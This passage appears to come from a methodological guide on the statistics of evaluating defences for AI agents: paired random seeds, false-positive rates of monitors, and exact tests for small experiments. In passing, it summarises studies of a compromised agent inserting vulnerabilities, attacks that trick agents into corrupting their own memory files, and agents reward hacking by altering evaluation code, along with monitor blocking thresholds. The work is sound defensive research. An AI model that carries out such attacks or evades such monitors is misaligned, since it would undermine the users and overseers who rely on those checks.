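Under the mixed objective, the paired interval excludes zero and the unpaired interval includes it. Both come from the same 44 runs, so they share a midpoint and are not conflicting results from two experiments. The unpaired interval is wider because it treats the runs as unrelated. It is roughly as wide as it would have been with independent seeds, but a real experiment with independent seeds would also have produced a different estimate, perhaps closer to zero or further away.

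Sharma converts the gain into an effective sample size, the number of independently seeded runs that would give the same precision as r paired runs:

```
r_eff  =  r × (σ₁² + σ₀²) / (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)

       ≈  r / (1 − ρ)     when the two variances are similar
```

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome in the two configurations. For wealth inequality under the mixed objective, the short form gives 44/(1 − 0.963), or about 1,190 runs. The widths of the published intervals imply fewer, roughly 930, probably in part because the variances are unequal. For the output objective, the short form gives 138 runs. In the signpost experiment, 20 paired episodes are equivalent to about 30 independent ones, or about 16 after the success moves to seed 1008.

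These figures are rough because the correlation is itself an estimate. With 22 seeds and a measured correlation of 0.68, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.36 to 0.86 for the true correlation. The 44 runs could then be equivalent to anywhere from 69 to 300 independent runs.

Sharma also reports that pairing made small experiments more likely to get the direction of the effect right. The small experiments were subsets of the same 22 seeds, and the "right" direction was the estimate from all 22, so the test measures agreement with the full experiment, not with the true effect. One economic claim goes further than the data. Sharma writes that wealth and income inequality both fell under the mixed objective and under the inequality objective, but under the inequality objective the estimated income Gini rose slightly, and the interval for the change included zero.

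The main finding, that pairing can save a great deal of computing, is convincing for this simulator. Paired runs are highly correlated because different seeds lead to very different economies. Under the mixed objective, output typically differed about 16 times as much between seeds as between the two policies on one seed. In a small grid world with a fixed layout, the seed may have no comparable effect. Sharma acknowledges that the study covers one simulator and one kind of change, and that a negative correlation would make pairing less efficient than independent seeds.

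### When pairing fades

Two episodes with the same seed are identical until the defence first changes what happens. Suppose that at step 3 a defence turns the agent left when it would otherwise have gone right. The same random slip still occurs at step 7 in both episodes, but in one the agent only loses a move in an open corridor, while in the other it misses the turn to the goal. The longer the episodes continue after they diverge, the less correlated their outcomes become. A defence that acts late, or that ends the episode when it acts, therefore preserves much more of the correlation than one that diverts the agent at the start.

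Kahn and Mann anticipated this for their bombing campaigns. They thought that if the two strategies lost different numbers of aircraft, the campaigns could develop quite differently, and the same random numbers would then produce less correlation.

In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues measured the loss in simulated epidemics. In one simulation, they compared ending a male circumcision programme against HIV with continuing it for five more years. They ran 500 seeds with each of two random number systems. One drew everything from a single generator, and the other matched the draws for every person, decision and month. Both systems used the same seeds for the two policies, so comparing the systems shows how much aligning the draws adds to sharing a seed.

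The unaligned system would have needed 24 times as many runs to estimate infections prevented over 5 years with the same precision. The ratio fell to 2.3 over 20 years and 1.4 over 50 years. By year 50, the programme had affected most people in the simulation, directly or indirectly, and the two histories had little left in common.

The benefit of alignment also depends on the size of the change. In another simulation, Klein and colleagues gave mothers a treatment against severe bleeding after birth. Alignment reduced the number of runs needed to measure maternal deaths by a factor of 38 when the treatment reached 10% of mothers, but only by a factor of 3 when it reached 90%. This matches the limit on yes-or-no outcomes, which can't be highly correlated between two scenarios that differ a lot.

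Learning runs with the same training seed start to diverge when the defence first changes a reward. The next update gives the two agents different weights, and the gap can grow as it does after a single different random draw. The shared seed may still matter through the layout or the initial weights. Sharma's learning runs stayed highly correlated, but we can't assume in advance that runs on another task will.

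For learning agents, the experimenter should average each agent's test episodes into one number and then pair these numbers by training seed, because extra test episodes can't replace extra training runs.

### Checking whether the pairing worked

Experimenters can compute the correlation across seeds to see how much the pairing helped, and publish it next to the difference. For yes-or-no outcomes, publishing the four counts in the first rows of the table above (both, only off, only on, neither) is better, because a reader can derive both the correlation and the standard error from them. With ten seeds, moving a single success changed the correlation from 0.33 to −0.22. The correlation is also undefined if one configuration has the same outcome on every seed, but the four counts can still be reported.

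A low correlation can mean that the trajectories really diverged or that the random streams were never aligned. To help tell which, the experimenter can use the action logs to find the first step at which the two configurations' actions differ on each seed, and check whether the defence had intervened by then. If the actions differ before any intervention, the fault is in the program. The silent-mode test exposes the same fault. Buffalo and colleagues propose a similar test for epidemic models, using a placebo vaccine that uses random draws but has no effect. They add that identical results don't prove the draws are aligned.

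Klein and colleagues plot the correlation over simulated time, which shows when it is lost. A grid-world experimenter could plot the correlation for the agent's distance from the goal after each step. A sharp drop in correlation is expected at the step where the defence usually intervenes, but a drop at step 1 is suspicious unless the defence acts that early.

If the correlation is zero, a paired analysis needs a slightly wider confidence interval than an unpaired one. Sharma describes this case as equivalent to independent evaluation, which is true only of the variance itself. With ten seeds, the paired analysis has to estimate that variance from ten differences instead of twenty outcomes, so by the usual formula for averages, its 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side instead of 2.10. With equal variances, the correlation has to exceed about 0.14 for the paired interval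 to be narrower, or about 0.31 with five seeds.

The analysis should follow how the experimenter assigned the seeds before the runs, so it would be a mistake to compute both paired and unpaired intervals and publish the narrower one. Patterson and colleagues recommend showing an interval for the difference between two algorithms, because separate intervals for each can overlap even when a paired analysis shows a clear difference.

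### The two-by-two design

Running all four configurations on every seed lets the experimenter ask whether the defence does more under attack than without one. The answer is a difference between two differences, computed within each seed:

```
contrast  =  (defence on − defence off, under attack)
           − (defence on − defence off, without attack)
```

The outcome has to mean the same thing in all four cells. Task completion meets this requirement, but attack success doesn't, because it is undefined in episodes without an attack. In the path-finding experiment described earlier, training against attacks raised task completion by 56.7 percentage points under the worst attack and by 0.9 points without one, so the difference between these gains is 55.8 points. Part of this difference arises because agents that weren't under attack already succeeded 95.8% of the time and couldn't improve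 by much.

The halting defence is a poor example here, because an agent it halts doesn't complete its task either. Suppose the operator replaces it with a defence that sends a suspicious agent back to the start to try again, and runs all four configurations on seeds 1000 to 1009. In the table, +1 means the agent completed its task only with the defence on, −1 means it did so only with the defence off, and 0 means the defence made no difference.

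| Seed | Effect under attack | Effect without attack | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| 1001 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1002 to 1004 | +1 each | 0 each | +1 each |
| 1005 to 1009 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0** | **0.5** |
| **Standard error** | **0.167** | **0.149** | **0.224** |

Without an attack, the defence cost the agent one task and rescued another, for an average effect of zero. Subtracting this zero leaves the estimate at 0.5 but raises the standard error by a third, because the second difference contributes its own randomness. The variance formula applies again, with the two differences in place of the two outcomes:

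```
Var(contrast)  =  Var(effect under attack) + Var(effect without attack)
                − 2 Cov(effect under attack, effect without attack)
```

In this example the covariance is zero, so the variances add. If all four outcomes had the same variance and every pair had the same correlation, the contrast would have twice the variance of a simple difference. Matching the precision of the simple difference would then take twice as many seeds and, because each seed needs four episodes instead of two, four times as many episodes.

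Pairing can remove less variation in the second subtraction, because each simple difference already excludes the general difficulty of a seed, such as a long route to the goal. The second subtraction can only remove seed-specific variation in the defence's effect that appears both with and without an attack, for example if the defence always misjudges one kind of layout. There may be little of this shared variation when an attack sends the agent somewhere it would never otherwise go.

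Sharing seeds among all four configurations also makes the comparisons depend on one another. If the undefended agent under attack happens to do badly on these ten seeds, every comparison that uses its results will make the other configuration look better than it should. Conway, Johnson and Maxwell noted in 1959 that common random numbers are harder to analyse with more than two alternatives. Computing a single contrast for each seed avoids much of this difficulty, because it reduces the four outcomes to one number and the seeds remain independent of one another. To compute it in the signpost experiment, the experimenter would have to run clean episodes on seeds 1000 to 1009, in addition to the twenty from seed base 5000.

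## Measuring false positives on separate seeds

In the signpost experiment, the defence cut successful attacks from eight in ten to three in ten, but this means little until the experimenter knows how often the defence halts an agent that nobody is attacking. The experimenter can't measure this on attacked episodes, because an alarm there may be correct. The measurement needs clean episodes that weren't used to tune the defence.

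### A threshold that fits its own data

Suppose the defence computes a suspicion score at every step and halts the agent when the score exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the experimenter runs the defence in silent mode on 20 clean episodes and takes the highest score in any of them. These episodes would then show no false alarms even if the scores were pure noise, because none of their scores can exceed the threshold.

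A new clean episode can still score above that maximum. Its score and the 20 tuning scores all come from random seeds, so each of the 21 is equally likely to be the highest. The new episode therefore sets off a false alarm with probability 1/21, or about 4.8% (slightly less if scores can tie). With m tuning episodes the probability is 1/(m + 1), so an average false positive rate of 1% requires 99 tuning episodes.

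The 4.8% is an average over many possible tuning sets, and an unlucky set gives a threshold with a higher false-positive rate. The true rate exceeds 10% if all 20 tuning scores miss the top tenth of clean scores, which has probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.

Tuning more thresholds makes the problem worse. If the defence monitors three signals and the experimenter sets each threshold at the signal's highest value from the 20 tuning episodes, those episodes still show no alarms, but the probability of an alarm in a new episode can be up to 3/21, or 14%.

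A false-positive rate measured on development data can be higher or lower than the rate on new data. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in coding agents, reports that a rule-based detector's false-positive rate was 18.6% on the templates used to develop it and 77.8% on held-out templates, while a language-model judge's rate fell from 36.4% to 5.6%.

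A higher threshold for blocking actions causes fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing groups of language-model agents. In one of their tests, several agents fix bugs in a shared code base while a compromised agent tries to slip in vulnerabilities. A smaller model rates how suspicious each action is from 0 to 1, and the system blocks any action whose score reaches the threshold.

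| Blocking threshold | Attack success | False blocks in 50 clean tasks | Bugs fixed in clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72% | 0 | 55.5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 52.0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 58.0% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 59.5% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a false block does. Here it seems to do little, because a blocked agent can try again another way. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of bugs fixed fell by 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 9.0 to a gain of 2.0. With the signpost defence, the agent cannot try again, because each false alarm ends the task.

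Hagag and colleagues present the thresholds side by side without claiming that one is best. But anyone who picks 0.8 because of its results in this table has tuned the monitor on these 50 tasks. Ten false blocks is then probably an underestimate, and a fair estimate requires new tasks.

### Seed bases, and how blocks collide

The signpost experiment needs three blocks of seeds.

| Purpose | Seed base | Seeds |
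|---|---|---|
| Attacked episodes, with the defence off and on | 1000 | 1000 to 1009 |
| Clean tuning | 3000 | 3000 to 3019 |
| Clean testing | 5000 | 5000 to 5019 |

The experimenter finalises the defence on the tuning block and then runs the test block once. If the experimenter changes the threshold because of an alarm on seed 5007, the test block has become a tuning block, and the next test needs a new seed base, such as 7000. Attacked episodes also need a separate block of tuning seeds. If the experimenter chooses the threshold by counting how many attacks it stops on seeds 1000 to 1009, the attack success rate on those seeds has been tuned too.

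Seed blocks overlap when a run has more episodes than the gap between seed bases. If the experimenter later decides that 20 tuning episodes are too few and runs 2,500, the tuning block extends from 3000 to 5499 and contains all 20 test seeds. If the threshold is again the highest tuning score, no test episode can raise an alarm, because its score was among those used to set the threshold. The program doesn't warn about the overlap, so the result looks like a valid test with no false positives.

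Episodes within a block can also share seeds. Suppose a program runs 50 episodes for each of ten starting seeds, 1000 to 1009, and seeds each episode with the starting seed plus the episode's number, from 0 to 49. The second episode of seed 1000 then has the same seed as the first episode of seed 1001, and the 500 episodes use only 59 different seeds, 1000 to 1058.

Wide gaps make collisions less likely. The MiniGrid study mentioned earlier left room for about five million layouts between its two seed bases. A check at the start of the program is safer, because it still works after someone changes the number of episodes:

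```
blocks = {
    "attacked":     range(1000, 1000 + n_attacked),
    "clean tuning": range(3000, 3000 + n_tuning),
    "clean test":   range(5000, 5000 + n_test),
}
for each pair of blocks:
    if they share a seed: stop with an error
```

### Clean twins on the attack seeds

The two-by-two design in the previous section also runs clean episodes on the attack seeds. Each is the clean twin of an attacked episode, with the same seed and defence but no attack. With aligned random streams, the two episodes are identical until the attack corrupts the signpost, so the twin shows what the defence would have done without the attack.

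| Alarm under attack | Alarm in the twin | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The attack caused the alarm |
| yes | yes | The defence would have raised an alarm without the attack |
| no | yes | The attack prevented a false alarm, for instance by changing the agent's route |
| no | no | The defence did not react to this world or to the attack |

In the signpost experiment, the defence stopped the attack on seeds 1003 to 1007. Suppose it also halts the agent in the twins of 1003 and 1004, perhaps because a wall forces a long detour that looks suspicious. The attack success rate would still be 30%, but only three of the five stopped attacks would be evidence that the defence detects corrupted signposts. The experimenter should also compare when the alarms occur, because an alarm at step 4 in one episode and one at step 30 in its twin may have different causes.

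The false-positive rate is better measured on separate seeds than on the twins, although the twins are also clean episodes. The twins would work if the attack seeds were a random sample and nobody had tuned anything on them. In practice, experimenters look at their attack seeds more than any others during development. They may also have dropped seeds on which the attack could not work, such as those where the agent never passes the signpost, and the remaining worlds are then not typical of ordinary use. Separate seeds avoid both problems and let the experimenter run many more clean episodes than attacked ones. The twin is still needed to find out why the defence raised an alarm on a particular attack seed, such as 1003.

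Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, fitted their detectors on one set of clean runs and measured false positives on another. They studied agents that run on a user's own machine and can edit the files that store their memory, instructions and settings. The attack tricks an agent into corrupting those files. They used 176 clean runs from 81 scenarios for fitting and 60 from 20 other scenarios for measuring false positives, and they fixed the test set before scoring any detector. They left another 21 clean twins out of the false-positive rate.

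The twins made it possible to check whether system logs contain evidence specific to an attack. In 13 of the attacked runs, the malicious content arrived in a file, and in 12 of these the logs linked the agent's reading of that file to its later change to its own files. But the logs showed the corresponding link in all 13 clean twins, so the link shows how a change came about, not whether it was malicious.

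Hagag and colleagues also run a clean version of every attacked condition, with the same agents, connections and defence. In the coding test, both versions use the same 50 tasks. The test of browser agents uses 100 harmful tasks and 52 harmless ones, so results can be compared between configurations but not task by task.

### Different seeds, same world

Two different seeds can produce the same world. Take a version of the 5-by-5 grid without walls, in which the program draws only a start cell and a different goal cell. There are 25 × 24 = 600 possible layouts. If the experimenter tunes on 200 seeds, the chance that a test episode repeats one of the tuning layouts is:

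```
1 − (599/600)^200  =  0.28
```

About 28% of test episodes take place in a layout already used for tuning, even though the tuning and test blocks share no seeds. The agent's slips will differ, so these episodes are not exact reruns.

The repeated layouts matter if the claim is about unfamiliar layouts, because they can make the defence look better than it is. A defence that never raises a false alarm on a tuning layout but does so in 7% of episodes elsewhere would have an overall false-alarm rate of 5% in the test. If the agent will be used only in the same 600 layouts, the test is fair, because about 28% of its future episodes will also be in tuning layouts.

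If the suspicion score depends only on distances, a rotated or mirrored layout also counts as a repeat, because its score is the same. Only 85 of the 600 layouts are then distinct, and about 91% of test episodes would repeat a tuning layout. Osei's cleaning world has a single fixed layout, so every test episode there would be a repeat.

The experimenter should therefore check layouts for duplicates as well as seeds. The program can record a fingerprint of everything it draws before the first step and compare the blocks:

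```
seen    = {fingerprint(layout(s)) for s in tuning_seeds}
repeats = [s for s in test_seeds if fingerprint(layout(s)) in seen]
```

If some layouts repeat, the experimenter can report the false-positive rate separately for new and repeated layouts. A stricter design first divides the layouts themselves into a tuning set and a test set, then draws episodes from each. When there are as few as 600 layouts, running all of them may be simplest. A random block of 299 seeds would cover only about 236 of them.

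### What an alarm-free test shows

The defence raised no alarms on seeds 5000 to 5019, so its measured false-positive rate is 0%. To see which true rates fit this result, suppose the true rate is p and the episodes are independent. The probability of n episodes without an alarm is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n  =  0.05

p  =  1 − 0.05^(1/n)

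n = 20:   p  =  1 − 0.05^(1/20)  =  0.139
```

If a defence raises no alarms in 20 clean episodes, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 14%. A defence that halts 13.9% of innocent agents would still produce this result one time in twenty. A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact method, would extend to 16.8%.

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n after n episodes without an alarm, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives 15% for 20 episodes and becomes more accurate as n grows.

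| Clean episodes, none with an alarm | Upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Showing a rate below 1% thus takes 299 alarm-free episodes. This test has low power, since a defence with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing. An experimenter who expects an occasional false alarm can instead plan to run 473 episodes, which also establishes a rate below 1% if at most one episode has an alarm. The experimenter has to choose this number in advance, because running 299 episodes and extending to 473 only after an alarm gives the defence two chances to pass. A defence with a true rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

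The bound also applies to the threshold tuned at the start of this section. When the experimenter sets a single threshold at the highest of 20 clean scores, there is a 5% chance that its true false-positive rate exceeds 13.9%. The tuning episodes can't be used to estimate the rate, but in this one case they support the same bound as 20 new episodes. The bound no longer holds with more tuning. With three thresholds, the average false-positive rate can be 14.3%, which is above 13.9%.

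### Rates per step and per episode

To compare a per-step false-positive rate, such as Gallego's, with a per-episode one, the experimenter has to convert the per-step rate. If errors are independent, a rate of q per step gives a rate of 1 − (1 − q)^T over an episode of T steps. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step will then raise at least one false alarm in 4.9% of 50-step episodes and 9.5% of 100-step episodes. To keep the rate below 1% over 50 steps, the per-step rate must be about 0.02%. Clean test episodes should therefore be about as long as the episodes in which the defence will be used.

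False positives tend to cluster, because whatever makes an agent look suspicious at one step is often still there at the next. With 50-step episodes, errors on 0.1% of steps could affect as few as 0.1% of episodes, if they fill every episode they occur in, or as many as 5%, if no episode has more than one. It is therefore better to count the affected episodes directly.

Hagag and colleagues' coding test shows this clustering. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor made 27 false blocks across 14 of the 50 clean tasks. If each block had landed in a random task, about 21 tasks would have had at least one. The false-positive rate per task is 14/50, or 28%, which can't be calculated from the number of blocks alone.

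Counting steps instead of episodes doesn't make a small test more informative either. Twenty alarm-free episodes of 50 steps are 1,000 alarm-free steps, and the zero-event formula gives an upper bound of 0.3% per step. Converting that bound back to 50-step episodes gives 13.9% again.

### Clean episodes that resemble attacks

A clean set can be large, separate and free of duplicates, but still too easy. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents that train machine-learning models and could cheat by changing the evaluation code or reading the test data. Its detectors raised no false alarms in 960 clean episodes, 120 for each combination of two language models and four security settings. For a single combination, 0 in 120 gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the false-positive rate.

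The agent in the clean episodes makes no changes, so it can't alter the evaluation script, which is one of the main signs of cheating. The benchmark counts any change to that script as attempted tampering, even an honest bug fix, and the clean episodes don't show how often such false positives might occur. They do show that the detectors don't flag an agent that does nothing, which is a useful but weak test. The episodes also cover only three tasks, with 40 episodes each, and the 40 runs of each task are probably much alike because the agent does nothing.

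The false positive rate also depends on how experimenters label borderline cases. In the least protected setting, the reported score differed from the trusted one in 7 of the 120 clean episodes for one model and 4 for the other. Atinafu and Cohen label these inconclusive, because noise can cause such a mismatch and there was no evidence of tampering. This rule is reasonable, but counting the mismatches as false alarms would have given rates of 5.8% and 3.3% instead of zero. Experimenters should fix the rule for such cases before the test.

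Chen and colleagues' clean set is harder, because in 32 of the 60 clean test runs the agent had a legitimate reason to change its own files. AIDE, a program that reports any change to protected files, caught 52 of 55 attacks. It also flagged all 32 clean runs with legitimate changes and none of the other 28. Its false-positive rate of 53% is therefore the share of clean runs that contained a change, and could have been anywhere from 0% to 100% with a different mix of clean runs.

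For the signpost defence, the equivalent would be clean episodes in which an innocent agent makes a long detour, slips several times or doubles back. If the random seeds rarely produce such episodes, the experimenter can build a separate set of them and report the false-positive rate on that set alongside the ordinary rate. Combining the two sets would give a rate that depends mainly on how many difficult episodes the experimenter chose to add.

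Chen and colleagues ran each of their 20 test scenarios three times. Because runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes, they computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios. The interval for AIDE's false-positive rate is 33% to 73%. Treating the 60 runs as independent would have given about 41% to 65% by the Wilson method, another standard way to compute an interval for a proportion. Similarly, if a detector had raised no alarms in these 60 runs, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 4.9% if the runs were independent, but 13.9% if the three runs of each scenario always agreed.

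## Significance tests for a handful of paired seeds

With ten seeds, the experimenter can find the signpost experiment's p-value by counting. The count depends on which seeds changed as well as on the two attack success rates.

### McNemar's exact test

The ten pairs of outcomes fit into a two-by-two table.

| | Defence on: attack succeeds | Defence on: attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence off: attack succeeds** | 3 | 5 |
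| **Defence off: attack fails** | 0 | 2 |

McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, introduced a test for such tables that relies on a large-sample approximation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe an exact version, which needs no approximation. It starts from three probabilities for a random seed:

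```
a  =  the attack succeeds in both configurations
b  =  the attack succeeds only with the defence off
c  =  the attack succeeds only with the defence on

attack success rate, defence off  =  a + b
attack success rate, defence on   =  a + c
```

The two rates are equal exactly when b = c. If the defence leaves the attack success rate unchanged, each discordant seed is therefore equally likely to fall either way, like a fair coin. The other seeds drop out of the calculation. With m discordant seeds, of which k fall in the rarer direction, the two-sided p-value is

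```
p  =  2 × [C(m,0) + C(m,1) + ... + C(m,k)] / 2^m

original outcomes, 5 to 0:    p  =  2 × 1 / 32         =  0.0625
one success moved, 6 to 1:    p  =  2 × (1 + 7) / 128  =  0.125
```

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i seeds out of m. (An even split gives p = 1.) Neither result is significant at the 0.05 level.

The p-value is multiplied by 2 because the defence could have helped the attack. Without the doubling, a split of five discordant pairs to none gives 0.031. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), on agents that modify themselves and reuse a benchmark to check the result, uses this one-sided test and proves that its false-finding rate never exceeds the chosen level, whatever the number of discordant pairs. But a one-sided test is fair only if the experimenter chose it before the runs and would have treated any rise in attack success as no finding. Treating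 a rise that way is hard to justify for defences, since Bounite and Iklassov found one that made attacks more successful.

Pairs in which both versions of an agent get the same result don't affect the p-value in McNemar's exact test. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) compared ordinary language models with versions altered to weaken their refusals, on 30 computer-security tasks with five seeds each. For one Gemma model, the altered version succeeded in 16 of 150 runs and the original in none, which gives p = 0.00003. For Llama 3.1 8B, the original succeeded in 5 of 150 runs and the altered version in none. The test uses only the five discordant pairs, not the 145 in which both versions failed, so p = 0.0625, as in the ten-seed signpost experiment.

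A p-value of 0.0625 can understate the evidence that the signpost defence stops some attacks. The defence can only halt the agent, so if the streams are aligned and every run replays exactly, each of the five discordant seeds is an attack that the defence stopped. That is enough to conclude, without a coin-flip model, that the average effect is above zero, although its size remains uncertain. The test is needed when a defence could also help the attack, for instance by steering the agent elsewhere, or when identical reruns can differ, as they do with a remote model.

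### Why the same rates give different p-values

If the experimenter had run the two configurations on twenty different seeds, the standard choice would have been Fisher's exact test. There were 11 successful attacks in 20 episodes. If the defence made no difference, any 11 of the 20 episodes were equally likely to be the successful ones, and the test counts how often at least 8 of them would land among the ten undefended episodes:

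```
[C(10,8)×C(10,3) + C(10,9)×C(10,2) + C(10,10)×C(10,1)] / C(20,11)

=  (5,400 + 450 + 10) / 167,960  =  0.035,   doubled:  0.070
```

Fisher's test uses only the two totals, 8 of 10 and 3 of 10, so it gives p = 0.070 for both the original outcomes and the version with one success moved. McNemar's test uses the split of the discordant seeds, so it gives p = 0.0625 for the original outcomes, which split five to none, and p = 0.125 for the other version, which splits six to one. The five-to-none split is stronger evidence of a consistent effect, even though the difference is five in both cases.

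Fisher's test is wrong for shared seeds and can err in either direction. Suppose five seeds always produce opposite outcomes in the two configurations, and chance alone decides which configuration the attack beats. All five seeds will then favour the same configuration in one experiment out of 16, or 6.25%. Fisher's test gives five successes against none a p-value of 0.008, which greatly overstates the evidence. When the outcomes are positively correlated, as they usually are, the test tends to understate the evidence.

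Several other tests are available for the same data.

| Test | Original outcomes (5 to 0) | One success moved (6 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar, exact | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| McNemar, large-sample | 0.025 | 0.059 |
| Paired t-test | 0.015 | 0.052 |
| Fisher's exact test, ignoring the pairing | 0.070 | 0.070 |

The original outcomes are significant under three of these tests but not the other two, so the experimenter should choose the test before the runs.

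Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version and advise against ever using the exact test. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value, so the p-value for a five-to-none split falls from 0.0625 to 0.03125. In their medical example, which has 21 children and eight discordant pairs split seven to one, it falls from 0.070 to 0.039.

Fagerland and colleagues object that the exact test is too strict. With few pairs, its p-values come in large jumps, so its false-finding rate is usually well below the allowed 5%. They calculated this rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test's rate averaged 0.9% and never exceeded 2.8%. The mid-p test's rate peaked at 4.95% across all scenarios, although the test does not guarantee a rate below 5%.

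With ten seeds, if the defence has no effect and each seed has a 50% chance of being discordant, the exact test produces a false finding in 0.9% of experiments and the mid-p test in 2.7%. The mid-p test's rate of false findings stays below about 4.2% whatever the chance of a discordant seed. With five seeds, a five-to-none split in either direction is significant under the mid-p test, and if every seed is discordant, that split occurs by luck 6.25% of the time. The mid-p test is therefore a reasonable choice for ten seeds, provided the experimenter names it in advance, but a poor one for five.

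### The smallest attainable p-value

However well a defence works, n pairs can't produce an exact p-value below a certain floor. The most extreme result is that all n seeds are discordant in the same direction, which gives

```
smallest p, n pairs                  =  2 × (1/2)^n  =  2^(1−n)

smallest p, n separate seeds per arm  =  2 / C(2n,n)
```

The second line gives the smallest p-value possible with Fisher's test and other unpaired exact tests. The 2n episodes can be divided into two arms of n in C(2n,n) ways, and only two of these divisions, which mirror each other, put every success in one arm and every failure in the other. *Testing for Differences in Location or Dispersion*, a set of course notes, gives 252 divisions for five episodes per arm and 184,756 for ten.

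| Seeds per configuration | Smallest p, shared seeds | Smallest p, separate seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

A two-sided exact test on five pairs can't give a p-value below 0.05. Suppose an attack succeeds on all five seeds without a defence and on none with it. This is the strongest result five pairs can give in favour of the defence, but p is still 0.0625. If the two conditions had used different seeds, an unpaired exact test on the same ten outcomes would give p = 0.008.

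The smallest possible p-value is higher with pairing because fewer rearrangements are allowed. If the defence does nothing, the experimenter may swap the labels "on" and "off" within a seed, but not between seeds, because that would mix easy worlds with hard ones. Five seeds therefore give only 2^5 = 32 patterns. Pairing can thus remove noise from the estimate and still make the test coarser. If an experimenter can run only ten episodes and expects the defence to stop nearly every attack, ten different seeds are the better choice. With five episodes per arm, even four successful attacks without the defence and none with it would be significant (p = 0.048). A sixth shared seed also makes significance possible, but only if all six pairs differ in the same direction.

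Samples this small have been common in reinforcement learning. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, note that all the papers in an earlier review of deep reinforcement learning used five seeds or fewer.

### Tests for steps, damage and other graded outcomes

Attack success is a yes-or-no outcome, but an experimenter may also record how many steps the agent took or how much damage it did. Suppose a defence steers the agent away from suspicious cells. On eight seeds, it changes the damage in an attacked episode as follows, with positive numbers for damage avoided:

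```
+40  +30  +20  −1  −2  −3  −4  −5        average: +9.4
```

The **sign-flip permutation test** extends the coin-flip idea to such numbers. If the defence makes no difference, each seed's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2^8 = 256 patterns of signs are equally likely. The differences here add up to 75. The sum is 75 or more exactly when the three large differences are positive, whatever the signs of the five small ones. That gives 32 patterns, and another 32 give −75 or less, so p = 64/256 = 0.25.

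The **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** does the same, but first replaces the size of each difference with its rank. Here the damage of 1 to 5 points has ranks 1 to 5, and the savings of 20, 30 and 40 points have ranks 6, 7 and 8. A saving of 40 points then counts only slightly more than one of 20, and p rises to 0.74.

The **paired t-test** divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with the bell-shaped t distribution. For these data, the ratio is 1.48 and p is 0.18.

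None of the three p-values is significant, but the p-value of 0.74 makes the defence look useless, while the average suggests it might prevent a lot of damage. If the operator cares about total damage, a test based on the average is more appropriate, because ranks discard most of the information about the rare, severe episodes.

Seeds with no difference between the configurations don't affect the p-value of a sign-flip test, and the usual signed-rank procedure drops them. In the signed-rank test, differences of equal size share their average rank. If the outcome is yes or no, all the remaining differences have the same size, and exact versions of both tests reduce to McNemar's exact test. The contrast from the two-by-two design is also a graded outcome. In the earlier example with the retrying defence, four seeds had non-zero contrasts, all positive, so the sign-flip p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

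A sign-flip test can also handle repeated runs of the same task. David and Gervais averaged the differences over the five seeds of each task, then flipped the signs of whole tasks. The gaps for both Gemma models kept their direction. For Llama, the result would depend on how the five successes were spread across tasks. If all five came from one task, only that task would have a non-zero difference, and the p-value would be 1.

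Researchers disagree about which test should be the default. *GraphNetz* (2026), which presents a toolkit for comparing neural networks that process graphs, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for small samples. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, argues that researchers who compare search engines should abandon it. The signed-rank test is valid as a test of the average only if the differences are symmetric around their centre, whereas the t-test needs only their mean to be approximately normal, an approximation that improves as the sample grows.

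Urbano simulated differences with a true average of zero and counted how often each test wrongly found an effect. For one asymmetric distribution, the results were:

| Pairs | Paired t-test | Signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% |

The first row is zero because five pairs can't produce a significant signed-rank result. The t-test can reach significance with five pairs because it relies on an assumption about the shape of the data. Its false-finding rate with five pairs ranged from 2.4% to 8.4% across Urbano's four distributions.

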